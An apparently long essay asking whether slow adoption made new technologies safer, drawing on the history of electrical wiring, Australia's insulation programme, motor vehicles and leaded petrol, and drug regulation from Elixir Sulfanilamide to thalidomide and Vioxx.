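The forty-year delay in the factories did not protect people in the street, because electric companies had hung dangerous wires over Manhattan within a few years. In 1880 the Brush Electric Light Company began lighting parts of Fifth Avenue, 14th Street and 34th Street with arc lamps, which ran on high voltage and produced a very bright light between two carbon rods. By 1886 the city had more than 1,500 arc lamps. Stringing wires on poles cost much less than digging trenches, according to a City University of New York (CUNY) history of the period.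 The companies rarely shared poles, and their lines hung among telegraph, telephone and burglar alarm wires.

A telegraph wire could kill if a high-voltage wire touched it. On 15 April 1888 a boy named Streiffer touched a loose telegraph wire on East Broadway and died at once. Two men died in similar accidents within a month. The engineer Harold Brown listed all three deaths in a letter that the Edison archive catalogues as *Letter from Harold P Brown to New York Post, June 5th, 1889*, although it dates from 1888. Brown complained that after every such death the newspapers demanded that the wires go underground, and that everyone then forgot the matter.

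The deaths continued. *Letter from Harold P Brown to Thomas Alva Edison, October 22nd, 1889* names six people who had died from electric current in New York in the previous few weeks. At least four worked for electric or telegraph companies, and one was a fruit dealer. The last was John Feeks, a Western Union lineman who died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) describes how Mayor Hugh Grant then ordered the high-voltage arc lights off. More than a thousand of them stayed dark on the evening of 14 October.

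The figures may be unreliable, because Brown was campaigning against alternating current with help from the Edison company, which sold direct current. When he blamed thirty deaths on the alternating-current systems of Edison's rival George Westinghouse, a trade magazine investigated and could attribute at most two to them. Edison claimed to have a record of nearly a hundred deaths from high-voltage current. But nobody disputed that the wires were killing people.

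Grant's explanation, in a resolution to the city's Board of Electrical Control, was that the wires were "not being placed underground with a speed sufficient to insure the safety" of the public. Underground wiring had been available for as long as the danger had existed. Edison had buried his lines at Pearl Street in 1882, and New York had been trying to make other companies do the same since 1884. According to CUNY, businessmen such as Jay Gould, the head of Western Union, obtained court injunctions whenever the city passed an ordinance. Litigation and cost delayed the city by five years. Slower growth in the number of arc lamps would not have removed either obstacle, but it would have left fewer wires overhead during those years.

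In his November 1889 article *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, Edison attributed New York's high death toll to its having more wires per square mile than any other American city. He expected other cities' death tolls to catch up as they strung more wires. He opposed burying high-voltage lines because he thought they would leak current into neighbouring cables and so into houses. Instead, he wanted legal limits on voltage, which would also have crippled his competitors. Engineers later solved the problem by sending current over long distances at high voltage and lowering the voltage before it entered a house.

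Edison also noticed that the accidents were partly due to the age of the wires. Insulation that worked when it was new cracked after years of vibration and exposure to air. The fault that causes a shock may therefore take years to develop. Old wiring was still killing people long after New York had buried most of its cables. Electrical Review's *Big Apple a live wire* (2004) reports that a woman died of electric shock while walking her dog in the East Village. The utility Con Edison inspected 100,000 street-lighting columns and found stray voltage on 157 of them.

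### Remedies and the homes still to be wired

Fires in buildings brought a quicker response than the overhead wires did. In 1880, two years before Pearl Street opened, Edison patented a fuse, a thin conductor that melts and breaks the circuit when too much current flows. Fuses did not prevent every accident. When two of his company's underground conductors crossed near Wall Street, the current melted several feet of iron tubing and the paving stones above it, even though the conductors carried only 110 volts.

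Fire insurers were issuing wiring rules by the early 1880s. In 1889 a New York contractor advertised wiring "according to rules of Fire Underwriters" in The Electric Age, a trade journal. The contractor evidently thought customers would pay for compliance, and customers had good reason to, since an insurer could charge more for a badly wired building or refuse to cover it.

In 1893 the engineer William Merrill inspected electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair for insurers. The following year, with their support, he opened a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. An insurer could judge a switch or a cable by its test results. Several competing sets of wiring rules were in use, and in 1896 representatives of insurers, engineers and the electrical industry met to merge them. They published the first National Electrical Code in 1897. It had no legal force of its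 own, but cities could adopt it and insurers could require it.

The table sets the main remedies against the share of homes with electricity when each arrived.

| Date | Remedy | Homes with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 1880–82 | Fuses and buried cables in Edison's system | Almost none |
| 1889 onwards | New York removes or buries its overhead wires | Under 3% |
| 1894 | Insurers' testing laboratory | Under 3% |
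| 1897 | First National Electrical Code | About 3% or fewer |
| 1913 | Code makes grounding of ordinary household supplies compulsory | Between 8% and 35% |
| 1962 | Code requires grounded outlets throughout new homes | Nearly all |
| Early 1970s onwards | Code requires residual-current devices, first outdoors and then in bathrooms | Nearly all |

Grounding connects part of an electrical system to the earth, so stray current has a safer path than a person's body. A residual-current device, called a ground-fault circuit interrupter in the United States, compares the current flowing out along one wire with the current returning along the other. If the two differ by a few thousandths of an ampere, the missing current may be flowing through a person's body, and the device cuts the power within a fraction of a second.

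The main remedies for fire therefore came before mass use, but several of the main household remedies for shock came during or after it. One reason is that residual-current devices were hard to engineer, since they have to detect a very small leak and cut the power almost instantly. Another is that fire insurers lost money when a building burned down but not when a lineman died, and most American states had no workers' compensation laws until the 1910s. In the early 1890s New York's fire underwriters even opposed grounding, because they thought it would start fires.

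The United States did not register deaths in every state until 1933, so there is no complete national count to show whether deaths per connected home fell during the decisive years of electricity's spread. Later official statistics are better, and show about 1,100 accidental deaths from electric current in 1970 and fewer than 700 in 1990, although Americans used about twice as much electricity by then. Residual-current devices probably contributed to this decline, and better-insulated tools and stricter rules for workers may have too. Slow adoption cannot explain the fall, because nearly all Americans already had electricity by 1970.

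### A million Australian roofs

The Australian government's Home Insulation Program is an example of a familiar technology suddenly spreading fast. The government announced it in February 2009 in response to the financial crisis, and offered to pay for ceiling insulation in more than two million homes. Installers had previously insulated roughly 70,000 existing homes a year. Under the program, they insulated about 1.1 million before the government ended it in February 2010.

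Four young installers died, three from electric shock and one from heat. Two of the three had been fixing foil insulation with metal staples. Foil conducts electricity, so a staple that pierces a live cable can electrify the whole sheet. The danger was already known, because the same practice had killed three installers in New Zealand in 2007.

Ian Hanger's royal commission concluded in 2014 that the deaths would not have happened if the government had designed and run the programme properly. It criticised the rush to create jobs and the decision to drop compulsory training for installers and require it only for their supervisors.

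At the old pace, one death for every 275,000 homes would mean about one death every four years. The first death from a stapled cable came in October 2009. The government banned metal staples for foil within weeks, but another installer died using them the following February. Between those two deaths, installers reached several hundred thousand homes under the programme, compared with the fewer than 25,000 they would have reached at the old pace.

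But the programme doesn't show the effect of speed alone, because the government relaxed the training rule at the same time. A fast programme with trained installers and no foil might have killed nobody. Still, the two changes are hard to separate, because speed made it tempting to relax the rule. An industry can't train people for fifteen times as much work in a few months. American electrical work had grown more gradually. The Census Bureau counted 50,717 electricians in 1900, when about 3 percent of homes had electric light, and 212,964 in 1920.

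The programme's effect on the risk of house fires is less clear. Investigators linked more than 200 fires to it, which critics took as proof of shoddy work. Defenders replied that ceiling insulation had caused fires before 2009 too, and that fires had increased much less than installations, which would mean the risk per installation had fallen. But many of the earlier fires presumably started in homes insulated years before, so dividing them by one year's new installations makes the old risk look too high. The newly insulated homes had also had only months to catch fire. A fair comparison would follow both groups for the same time after installation. Without one, the fires are much weaker evidence against speed than the deaths are.

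### Slowness or insurers?

Slow adoption made electricity safer mainly by leaving most homes unwired until the rules existed. Wiring stays in a wall for decades, and a new code does little for a house that is already wired. Only about 3 percent of American homes had electric light at the end of the 1890s, so nearly all the others were first wired after the Code. It took more than forty years after Pearl Street for half of American homes to be wired. If it had taken only fifteen, the Code would have come too late for those homes.

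Faster growth might also have led to the Code sooner, since more fires would have cost insurers more money. Insurers wrote their first rules when electric companies had very few customers, so they probably did not need the full fifteen years to learn what a safe installation looked like.

The contrast between fires and overhead wires suggests that insurers did more to make electricity safe than slow adoption did. Both dangers arose in the same city in the same decade, while few people had electricity. Insurers had rules for indoor wiring within a few years, but the companies that owned the overhead wires fought a known remedy in court until the deaths became a public scandal. Visible harm eventually forced the mayor to act, though Brown's complaint shows that earlier deaths had been just as visible and changed little.

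Electricity's slow spread made the insurers' rules far more effective, but it could not have produced them. The 1962 requirement for grounded outlets did not benefit from slow spread, because nearly every American home already had wiring by then. The rule covered new homes, so tens of millions of older ones kept ungrounded outlets until their owners chose to replace them.

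## Did societies adapt to cars before the deaths mounted?

Americans took up the car much faster than they wired their homes. They had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900, 468,500 in 1910 and 9.2 million in 1920. The number doubled about every 20 months in the first decade and every 28 months in the second, compared with about six years for homes with electricity.

Unlike X-rays, which can cause cancer years later, car crashes injure people at once, and the cause is rarely in doubt. The number of deaths therefore depended on how long people took to respond. In 1900, when 36 Americans died in motor accidents, motoring was a novelty and people largely overlooked its risks, according to Sleet, Dinh-Zarr and Dellinger (2007). By 1920, motor accidents were killing 12,155 Americans a year.

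### Deaths per mile and deaths per year

The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes the longest series. These figures come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026):

| Year | Registered vehicles | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 36 | 36.0 |
| 1910 | 468,500 | 1,599 | 44.7 |
| 1920 | 9.2 million | 12,155 | 25.5 |
| 1930 | 26.7 million | 31,204 | 15.1 |
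| 1940 | 32.5 million | 32,914 | 10.9 |
| 1950 | 49.2 million | 33,186 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | 73.9 million | 36,399 | 5.1 |
| 1970 | 108.4 million | 53,816 | 4.9 |
| 1980 | 155.8 million | 51,091 | 3.4 |
| 1990 | 188.8 million | 44,599 | 2.1 |
| 2000 | 221.5 million | 41,945 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 242.1 million | 32,999 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 275.9 million | 39,007 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 297.5 million | 39,254 | 1.2 |

The earliest rates are doubtful. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody was estimating miles driven in 1913, so the mileages for the earliest years must be later reconstructions. FHWA's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) also notes that the vehicle counts include many estimates.

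Between 1921 and 1972, the death rate fell from 24.1 to 4.4 per 100 million vehicle miles. But Americans drove almost 23 times as many miles in 1972, so yearly deaths quadrupled. They peaked that year at 55,600, according to the Federal Highway Administration. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which excludes people who die more than 30 days after a crash, counts 54,589.

NHTSA's latest full-year estimate is 36,640 traffic deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate*, 2026). It estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, 2026).

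People have drawn opposite conclusions from these numbers. In 1999 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, counted road safety among the century's achievements. Its chief evidence, in *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, was a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile between 1925 and 1997. Richter, Barach and colleagues called the same record "a failure, not an achievement" in *Death and injury from motor vehicle crashes*. They pointed out that yearly deaths had stopped falling after 1991, and that most of the drop in deaths per mile came before the federal government began its safety programme in 1966.

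Their second point depends on how one measures the drop in the death rate. About three-quarters of the fall between 1925 and 1997, counted in deaths per 100 million miles, came before 1966. But in percentage terms the rate fell faster after 1966, by about 3.8 percent a year compared with 2.7 percent before.

Deaths per mile are a better measure of whether people were learning to drive, build and police cars more safely, though the rate can fall without any street becoming safer, because long trips on open highways add many miles at low risk. Yearly deaths are more useful for judging whether remedies arrived before the harm grew large. Almost 1.5 million Americans had died in car crashes by the end of 1965.

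Deaths per head followed a third pattern. They peaked in 1937 at 30.8 per 100,000 people, by the National Safety Council's count, fell to about 20 by 1961, and rose again to 26 by 1972. A person's chance of dying on the road was therefore highest when the country had about a tenth as many vehicles as it has now.

The death rate per mile mostly did not rise when driving boomed, as it should have if slow growth had been keeping people safe. Mileage more than doubled between 1921 and 1925, while the rate fell by 30 percent. In 1946, after wartime petrol rationing ended, mileage jumped by 36 percent and the rate fell by 13 percent. The rate did rise by 12 percent between 1961 and 1966, but mileage was then growing by less than 5 percent a year. That rise may be partly because baby boomers were reaching driving age.

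The boom of 1906 to 1909 fits the claim best, since the number of vehicles almost tripled and deaths per mile rose by two-thirds. But that rise is calculated from the doubtful mileage figures, and deaths per vehicle rose by only a fifth. Roads, cars and drivers were all changing in each of these periods, so the effect of growth in driving can't be isolated. Still, the periods give little support to the idea that Americans were safer when driving grew slowly.

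### Licences, signals and seat belts

The table sets some of the main remedies against the number of vehicles already on American roads.

| Date | Remedy | Registered vehicles | Vehicles per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Massachusetts and Missouri require driving licences | 33,000 | 0.4 |
| 1914 | Cleveland installs an electric traffic signal | 1.8 million | 18 |
| 1926 | First Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws | 22.2 million | 189 |
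| 1955 | Ford offers seat belts as an optional extra | 62.7 million | 378 |
| 1966 | Federal law authorises safety standards for new vehicles | 93.9 million | 478 |
| 1968 | Federal standard requires seat belts in new cars | 100.9 million | 503 |
| 1984 | First state law requiring people to wear seat belts | 166.2 million | 705 |

The dates of the first safety measures make the response look faster than it was, because the measures spread slowly. In 1930 only about half of the states required a driving licence, and fewer tested drivers before issuing one. South Dakota did not require licences until 1954. Traffic signals likewise could protect pedestrians only in cities that had installed them, such as Cleveland.

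Rules for drivers and streets came before most Americans had cars, or at least while ownership was still climbing steeply. Rules for the car itself came about forty years later, too late for the people who died in the meantime. The delay did less lasting damage than it would have with electrical wiring, because most owners replace a car within ten or twenty years, so even a late rule for new cars soon covers nearly the whole fleet.

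### Why the car itself changed last

In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes a struggle over who belonged in American streets. When cars arrived, people thought of streets as public places where pedestrians could walk and children could play. Newspapers, judges and grieving parents usually blamed the motorist for a death. Cities held safety parades and put up monuments to children killed by drivers.

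In 1923 about 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a law that would have required every car to have a mechanical governor limiting it to 25 miles an hour. The proposal would have put a safety device in the car itself, forty-three years before the federal law. Car dealers and motoring clubs campaigned hard against it, and voters rejected it.

Norton argues that the threat of such laws pushed the industry to organise. Its trade association offered newspapers a free service that turned the bare facts of an accident into a finished article, which often blamed the pedestrian. "Jaywalker" was an insult for a country person who didn't know how to behave in a city, and motoring groups popularised it as a name for anyone who crossed the street in the wrong place. In 1925 Los Angeles adopted a traffic code that largely confined pedestrians to crossings and became a model for other cities.

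From then until the 1960s, safety work concentrated on training and policing road users and on improving roads. Anyone who thinks careless people cause accidents will try to make people more careful, and has little reason to ask why a steering column goes through the driver's chest in an otherwise survivable collision.

The delay probably had other causes besides blame. Manufacturers did add better brakes, safety glass and steel bodies before 1966, and these improvements also helped sell cars. But engineers also lacked knowledge. In 1942 the American researcher Hugh DeHaven studied people who had survived falls from great heights, and concluded that a body can withstand enormous forces if something spreads them out. Engineers needed that idea before they could design a car to protect its occupants in a crash.

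Ignorance can explain the delay up to the 1940s or early 1950s, but not the following decade. By 1955 Ford was selling seat belts and padded dashboards, but most buyers and manufacturers showed little interest. Drivers' own caution created little demand for safer cars, though it should have protected people here because the danger was visible. Many drivers think accidents happen to worse drivers, and pedestrians have no say in which cars other people buy.

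### The federal law of 1966

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act and the Highway Safety Act in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused manufacturers of neglecting known dangers. The laws let the federal government set standards for vehicles and highways. William Haddon, a public health doctor, was the first director of the new safety agency. He studied crashes much as an epidemiologist studies a disease. He separated what happens before, during and after a crash, and looked for ways to change the person, the vehicle and the road at each stage.

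Carmakers added head rests, energy-absorbing steering wheels and shatter-resistant windscreens to new cars. Road builders added guardrails, barriers between opposing lanes and lamp posts that break away when hit. The CDC account calls the results rapid, because death rates were falling by 1970.

The new standards may not account for all of the decline in the death rate after 1966. In 1970 only cars built in the previous few years met them, and in 1981 just 11 percent of Americans were wearing seat belts. The death rate per mile had also been falling for decades before it rose in the early 1960s, so some of the later decline may have been a return to the earlier trend. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the standards had saved no lives on balance, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and killed more pedestrians.

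Later evidence favours the law. In a 2015 study for NHTSA, Charles Kahane estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, with seat belts accounting for more than half. He applied each device's effect on the risk of death in a crash to the crashes that occurred, so his method would miss some of the extra risk-taking that worried Peltzman. Even a much smaller figure would be a large benefit, but much of it came only after states began to require belt use in 1984. Use reached 68 percent by 1997.

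Speed also affected the number of deaths. During the oil crisis of 1974, the federal government introduced a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Traffic deaths fell by 16 percent in a year, while mileage fell by only 2.5 percent. The Cincinnati petitioners had tried to control speed half a century earlier.

### Smeed's formula

In 1949 the British statistician R. J. Smeed published a formula that seemed to predict a country's road deaths without any reference to its laws, roads or cars. He fitted it to figures from twenty countries for 1938:

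D = 0.0003 (N P²)^(1/3)

Here D is the number of deaths in a year, N is the number of registered vehicles and P is the population. For a country with 10 million people and 1 million vehicles, the formula predicts about 1,390 deaths a year. If the number of vehicles grows to 8 million and the population stays the same, predicted deaths double to about 2,780, but deaths per vehicle fall by three-quarters.

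Dividing the formula by N makes this pattern easier to see:

D/N = 0.0003 (N/P)^(−2/3)

Deaths per vehicle fall as vehicles become more common. Smeed seems to have explained this fatalistically. The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked with him during the Second World War, recalled him arguing that people drive recklessly until deaths reach the highest number they will tolerate.

The formula does not include time, which is awkward for the claim about slow adoption. Under it, a country that reaches a given level of ownership in ten years has the same yearly deaths at that point as one that takes fifty. The slower country will have suffered more deaths along the way, since it spends more years at each level.

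American figures show how well the formula held up:

| Year | Deaths the formula predicts | Recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 23,900 | 31,083 |
| 1972 | 52,100 | 55,600 |
| 2019 | 93,000 | 36,355 |

Smeed's formula was still very close to the actual number of deaths in 1972, more than twenty years after he published it. By 2019 it predicted over two and a half times the actual number. The formula ignores policy, so it cannot account for that gap. The timing fits the view that safer vehicles, seat belts and laws changed the relationship the formula describes, although better emergency medicine must have helped too.

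Critics also attacked the formula on statistical grounds. In the 1980s the Australian researcher David Andreassen objected to using a relationship fitted across countries to predict what would happen in any one of them. The version for deaths per vehicle also has N, the number of vehicles, on both sides. Deaths per vehicle would therefore fall as ownership rose even if road deaths depended only on population, so some of the apparent learning is an artifact of the arithmetic.

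### Countries that motorised later

In *Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth* (2005), Elizabeth Kopits and Maureen Cropper studied road deaths in 88 countries from 1963 to 1999. They treated deaths per person as vehicles per person multiplied by deaths per vehicle. As a poor country grows richer, vehicles per person rise faster than deaths per vehicle fall, so deaths per person rise. Deaths per person start to fall once income passes about $8,600 a head, in 1985 dollars adjusted for purchasing power, because deaths per vehicle then fall faster than vehicle ownership grows.

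"Traffic Fatalities and Economic Growth", by Kopits and Cropper, projected that world road deaths would rise by 66 percent between 2000 and 2020, with a fall of 28 percent in rich countries and a rise of 147 percent in India. But the World Health Organization estimates that road deaths fell by 5 percent between 2010 and 2021, to about 1.19 million a year.

Their curve relates deaths to income rather than to the speed of motorisation, so it cannot show whether countries that motorised faster had higher death rates. South Korea can be roughly compared with the United States. In 1991 South Korea had about 4.2 million vehicles, or 98 per 1,000 people, and about 13,400 road deaths, or 31 per 100,000 people. The United States had almost the same number of vehicles per person in 1921, but only 12 road deaths per 100,000 people.

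South Korea did much worse than America had at the same level of ownership, even though seat belts, crash standards and traffic signals had long existed. The speed of adoption is a poor explanation, because ownership had grown faster in America, which took eight years to go from 13 to 97 vehicles per 1,000 people. South Korea took eleven years for a similar rise. South Koreans in 1991 probably drove each vehicle further and faster than Americans had in 1921, which would make the same density of vehicles more dangerous.

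Countries that adopted cars later cut their death rates faster after the peak. South Korea's rate fell by more than four-fifths in thirty-two years, to about 5 per 100,000 people by 2023. The American rate took more than seventy years to fall by two-thirds from its 1937 peak. Japan's deaths peaked in 1970, and by 2008 its rate per head had fallen by three-quarters, while the American rate had only halved over the same years. Despite its long head start, the United States had 11.0 road deaths per 100,000 people in 2019, compared with 5.1 in the European Union, according to the International Transport Forum.

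Countries that adopted cars late could therefore use existing remedies, but their governments still had to put them into effect. In the 2010s the World Health Organization found that only 28 countries, with 7 percent of the world's people, had adequate laws on speed, drink-driving, helmets, seat belts and child restraints. A poor country can import used cars much sooner than it can build pavements, train traffic police and equip ambulances.

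### Leaded petrol

Cars also caused an invisible harm through leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead prevented engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that wastes power. Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923. People could use it without buying a new vehicle, since there were already 15 million vehicles that could run on it, and within about fifteen years most American petrol contained lead.

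The first warning came almost at once, in October 1924, when five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that was making the compound suffered hallucinations and convulsions and died. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and its makers suspended sales. At a conference called by the US Surgeon General in May 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the greater danger was slow poisoning of the public by exhaust fumes. He expected the poisoning to develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

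The Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure or wider use might reveal harm it had missed, and asked for the research to continue. The government didn't fund that research, and for decades most of it came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist funded by the lead industry. Factories meanwhile handled the compound more carefully, so the deaths that had caused the alarm became rare. People then became too confident about the slower harm, as they had after dealing with X-ray burns.

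A longer period with few users would probably not have exposed the harm from leaded gasoline. Lead from exhaust lowered children's IQ by a few points on average, which a doctor could not detect in a single child. Once the fuel was everywhere, investigators had no unexposed children for comparison. Kehoe treated the lead he found in nearly everyone's body as natural. But in 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had developed very clean methods of measuring lead to date the Earth, argued that typical levels in Americans were about a hundred times the natural ones.

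The American government first acted against leaded petrol to protect catalytic converters, which lead ruins. Manufacturers were about to fit them to new cars to meet limits on other pollutants, so the government required large filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from 1974. Evidence about health then sped up the phase-out. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that Massachusetts children with more lead in their milk teeth had lower scores on intelligence tests, even after he allowed for differences between their families. A national survey found that average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in leaded petrol.

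Researchers thus got some of their best evidence when use of leaded petrol fell, half a century after Henderson's warning. The United States banned it for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it at ordinary filling stations, stopped in July 2021.

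## Did slow release make medicines safe?

New medicines spread slowly because governments require it, whereas electricity spread slowly because of prices, old machinery and missing power lines. A company must test a drug on a few people, then on larger groups, and then satisfy a regulator before it can sell the drug to the general public. Human trials typically last five to ten years, and about 90 percent of the drugs that enter them never win approval (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*).

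The United States built most of this system in 1938 and 1962, both times after a drug had killed or injured large numbers of people. Slow release was therefore a deliberate safety measure for medicines, unlike the slow adoption of electricity or cars. But regulators also require particular tests, reject drugs and dictate warnings, so a good safety record would not show that the delay itself protected anyone.

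### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was one of the first effective drugs against bacterial infections, and American doctors had used it safely for some time as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which the law did not require it to check. In early September it began sending out 633 shipments.

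Doctors in Tulsa reported deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October, about five weeks later. The association's laboratory identified the poison and issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to trace bottles. More than 300 people went to hospital, according to AIHP's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, and 105 died.

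The search recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons Massengill had made. If the recovered gallons had killed people at the same rate as the others, more than 4,000 would have died. The response could be quick because the poison acted within days or weeks and all the victims had taken the same product. A few simple animal tests would have saved all the victims, whereas slower sales would have saved only some. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

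The FDA had no power to seize a drug for being dangerous. It could act only because the label was false, since "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it did not. According to the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) at Oxford, a bill to strengthen the law had been in preparation for several years, but drug companies had opposed it. As with New York's overhead wires, people already knew of a remedy, but it took deaths to get it adopted. From 1938, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

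### Thalidomide in West Germany and the United States

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Pharmacies sold it without a prescription, and pregnant women took it for sleeplessness and nausea. Taken in the early weeks of pregnancy, it can stop a baby's arms and legs from forming properly. By the usual estimate it harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, roughly half of them in West Germany, and many died in infancy. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, told Grünenthal he suspected the drug was causing the defects, and the company withdrew it that month.

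The American company Merrell had applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* explains that under the 1938 law, a drug could go on sale automatically unless the FDA objected. The FDA had sixty days to do so. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency, found the evidence of safety inadequate and repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day period each time. In early 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* reporting nerve damage in long-term users, and she asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

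The application was still pending when Lenz gave his warning. By then Merrell had handed out about 2.5 million tablets through more than a thousand American doctors, nominally for research, which did not legally require permission. Even so, the United States had only 17 known cases. If thalidomide had harmed American children at the West German rate, there would have been about 16,000 cases.

This is strong evidence that the delay protected Americans, because the same drug did enormous harm in a comparably rich country that let it onto the market. But it was doctors abroad, not American officials, who discovered the birth defects during those fourteen months, because women abroad were taking the drug. If nobody anywhere had taken thalidomide in that time, nobody would have learned of the danger without running the right tests. Rats and mice, the usual test animals, show little of the effect,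 though researchers later found it in rabbits. Kelsey's delay worked much like late adoption, which lets a country learn from injuries elsewhere.

Slower sales would have spared some West German families too, but the bigger problem there was that doctors took so long to link the injuries to thalidomide. The drug stayed on sale for four years, even though a child's injuries were visible at birth, about eight months after exposure. Lenz found the connection by asking the mothers of malformed babies what they had taken. Because the malformations were so rare that most doctors had never seen one, a cluster stood out, as the radium dial painters' jaw disease had.

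Congress responded in 1962 by amending the 1938 law. A drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval, and companies had to clear their plans for human trials with the agency in advance. They also had to prove that a drug worked, for which the FDA has generally required two large controlled trials. Requiring proof that a drug worked would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because thalidomide was an effective sedative. The rule on human trials would have more directly addressed Merrell's distribution of 2.5 million tablets.

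### What a trial can miss

Researchers test a new drug on progressively larger groups. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In phase 2 they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Phase 4 studies take place after approval, when anyone with a prescription can take the drug.

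If a harm strikes each patient with probability p, the chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how large p could be before a clean result becomes surprising, and usually set the threshold at 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*, which gives an upper limit on the risk when no cases occur in a trial. The group sizes below are illustrative.

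| Stage | People taking the drug | Upper limit on the risk if nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 50 | 1 in 17 |
| Phase 2 | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Phase 3 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Early sales | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 330,000 |

A trial of 3,000 patients has a 5 percent chance of missing a harm that affects one in 1,000 people and a 74 percent chance of missing one that affects one in 10,000. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer the rarer harm.

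Many trials are much smaller than this. In *FDA's Expedited Approval of Drugs is Based on Trials of 104 Patients* (2013), Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg found that new drugs with an expedited review had typically gone through trials with 104 patients, compared with 580 for other drugs. By the rule of three, if none of 104 patients suffers a given harm, the risk of it could still be as high as one in 35. That risk may be acceptable for someone with a fatal disease and no other treatment, but we learn little from such a small trial about how safe the drug would be for people who are less ill.

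Staged trials therefore protect people well against common harms that appear quickly, which would otherwise affect thousands before anyone reacted. They do less about rare harms, which people mostly discover once a drug is in use. Running the same trial for longer would not help much. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, notes that longer trials may not reveal rare side effects, reactions between drugs, or harm to groups that trials seldom include, such as children, the elderly and women who might become pregnant.

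### Vioxx

The rule of three also assumes that researchers would recognise a single case as caused by the drug. Many people who take no drug have heart attacks, so researchers can detect a drug that causes them only by comparing people who take it with people who don't.

Merck began selling rofecoxib, a painkiller with the brand name Vioxx, in the United States in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials beforehand, without a clear sign of harm to the heart. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because of evidence from a trial of about 2,600 people testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Those taking Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 people per year, compared with 0.78 for those taking a placebo.

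Suppose an earlier trial had given Vioxx to 1,000 such people and a placebo to another 1,000 for three months. Each group would have contributed 250 patient-years, with about four events expected in the Vioxx group and two in the placebo group. A difference of that size often arises by chance, so researchers could not have concluded anything from it. But if a million people took the drug for a year at the same excess risk, about 7,200 more of them would have an event. In *The Lancet* in 2005, the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States.

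Slower sales would have reduced this harm. The decisive trial needed a few thousand people and up to three years of treatment, and its result would have been the same if Merck had sold a tenth as much of the drug in the meantime.

A quicker response would also have saved many people. By March 2000, Merck had results from a trial of about 8,000 patients that showed more heart attacks with Vioxx than with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. The published report left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Someone raised concerns with the journal's editor as early as August 2001, but the journal did not publish an expression of concern until December 2005. Most American use of the drug came after that first trial.

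### Do faster approvals let more harm through?

Economists and political scientists have tested the effect of speed on drug safety more directly than anyone has for electricity or cars. Many of their studies use a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting deadlines. The agency promised to review 90% of applications within six months for important new drugs and twelve months for the rest, with the twelve-month deadline later cut to ten. It could lose tens of millions of dollars if it missed these targets.

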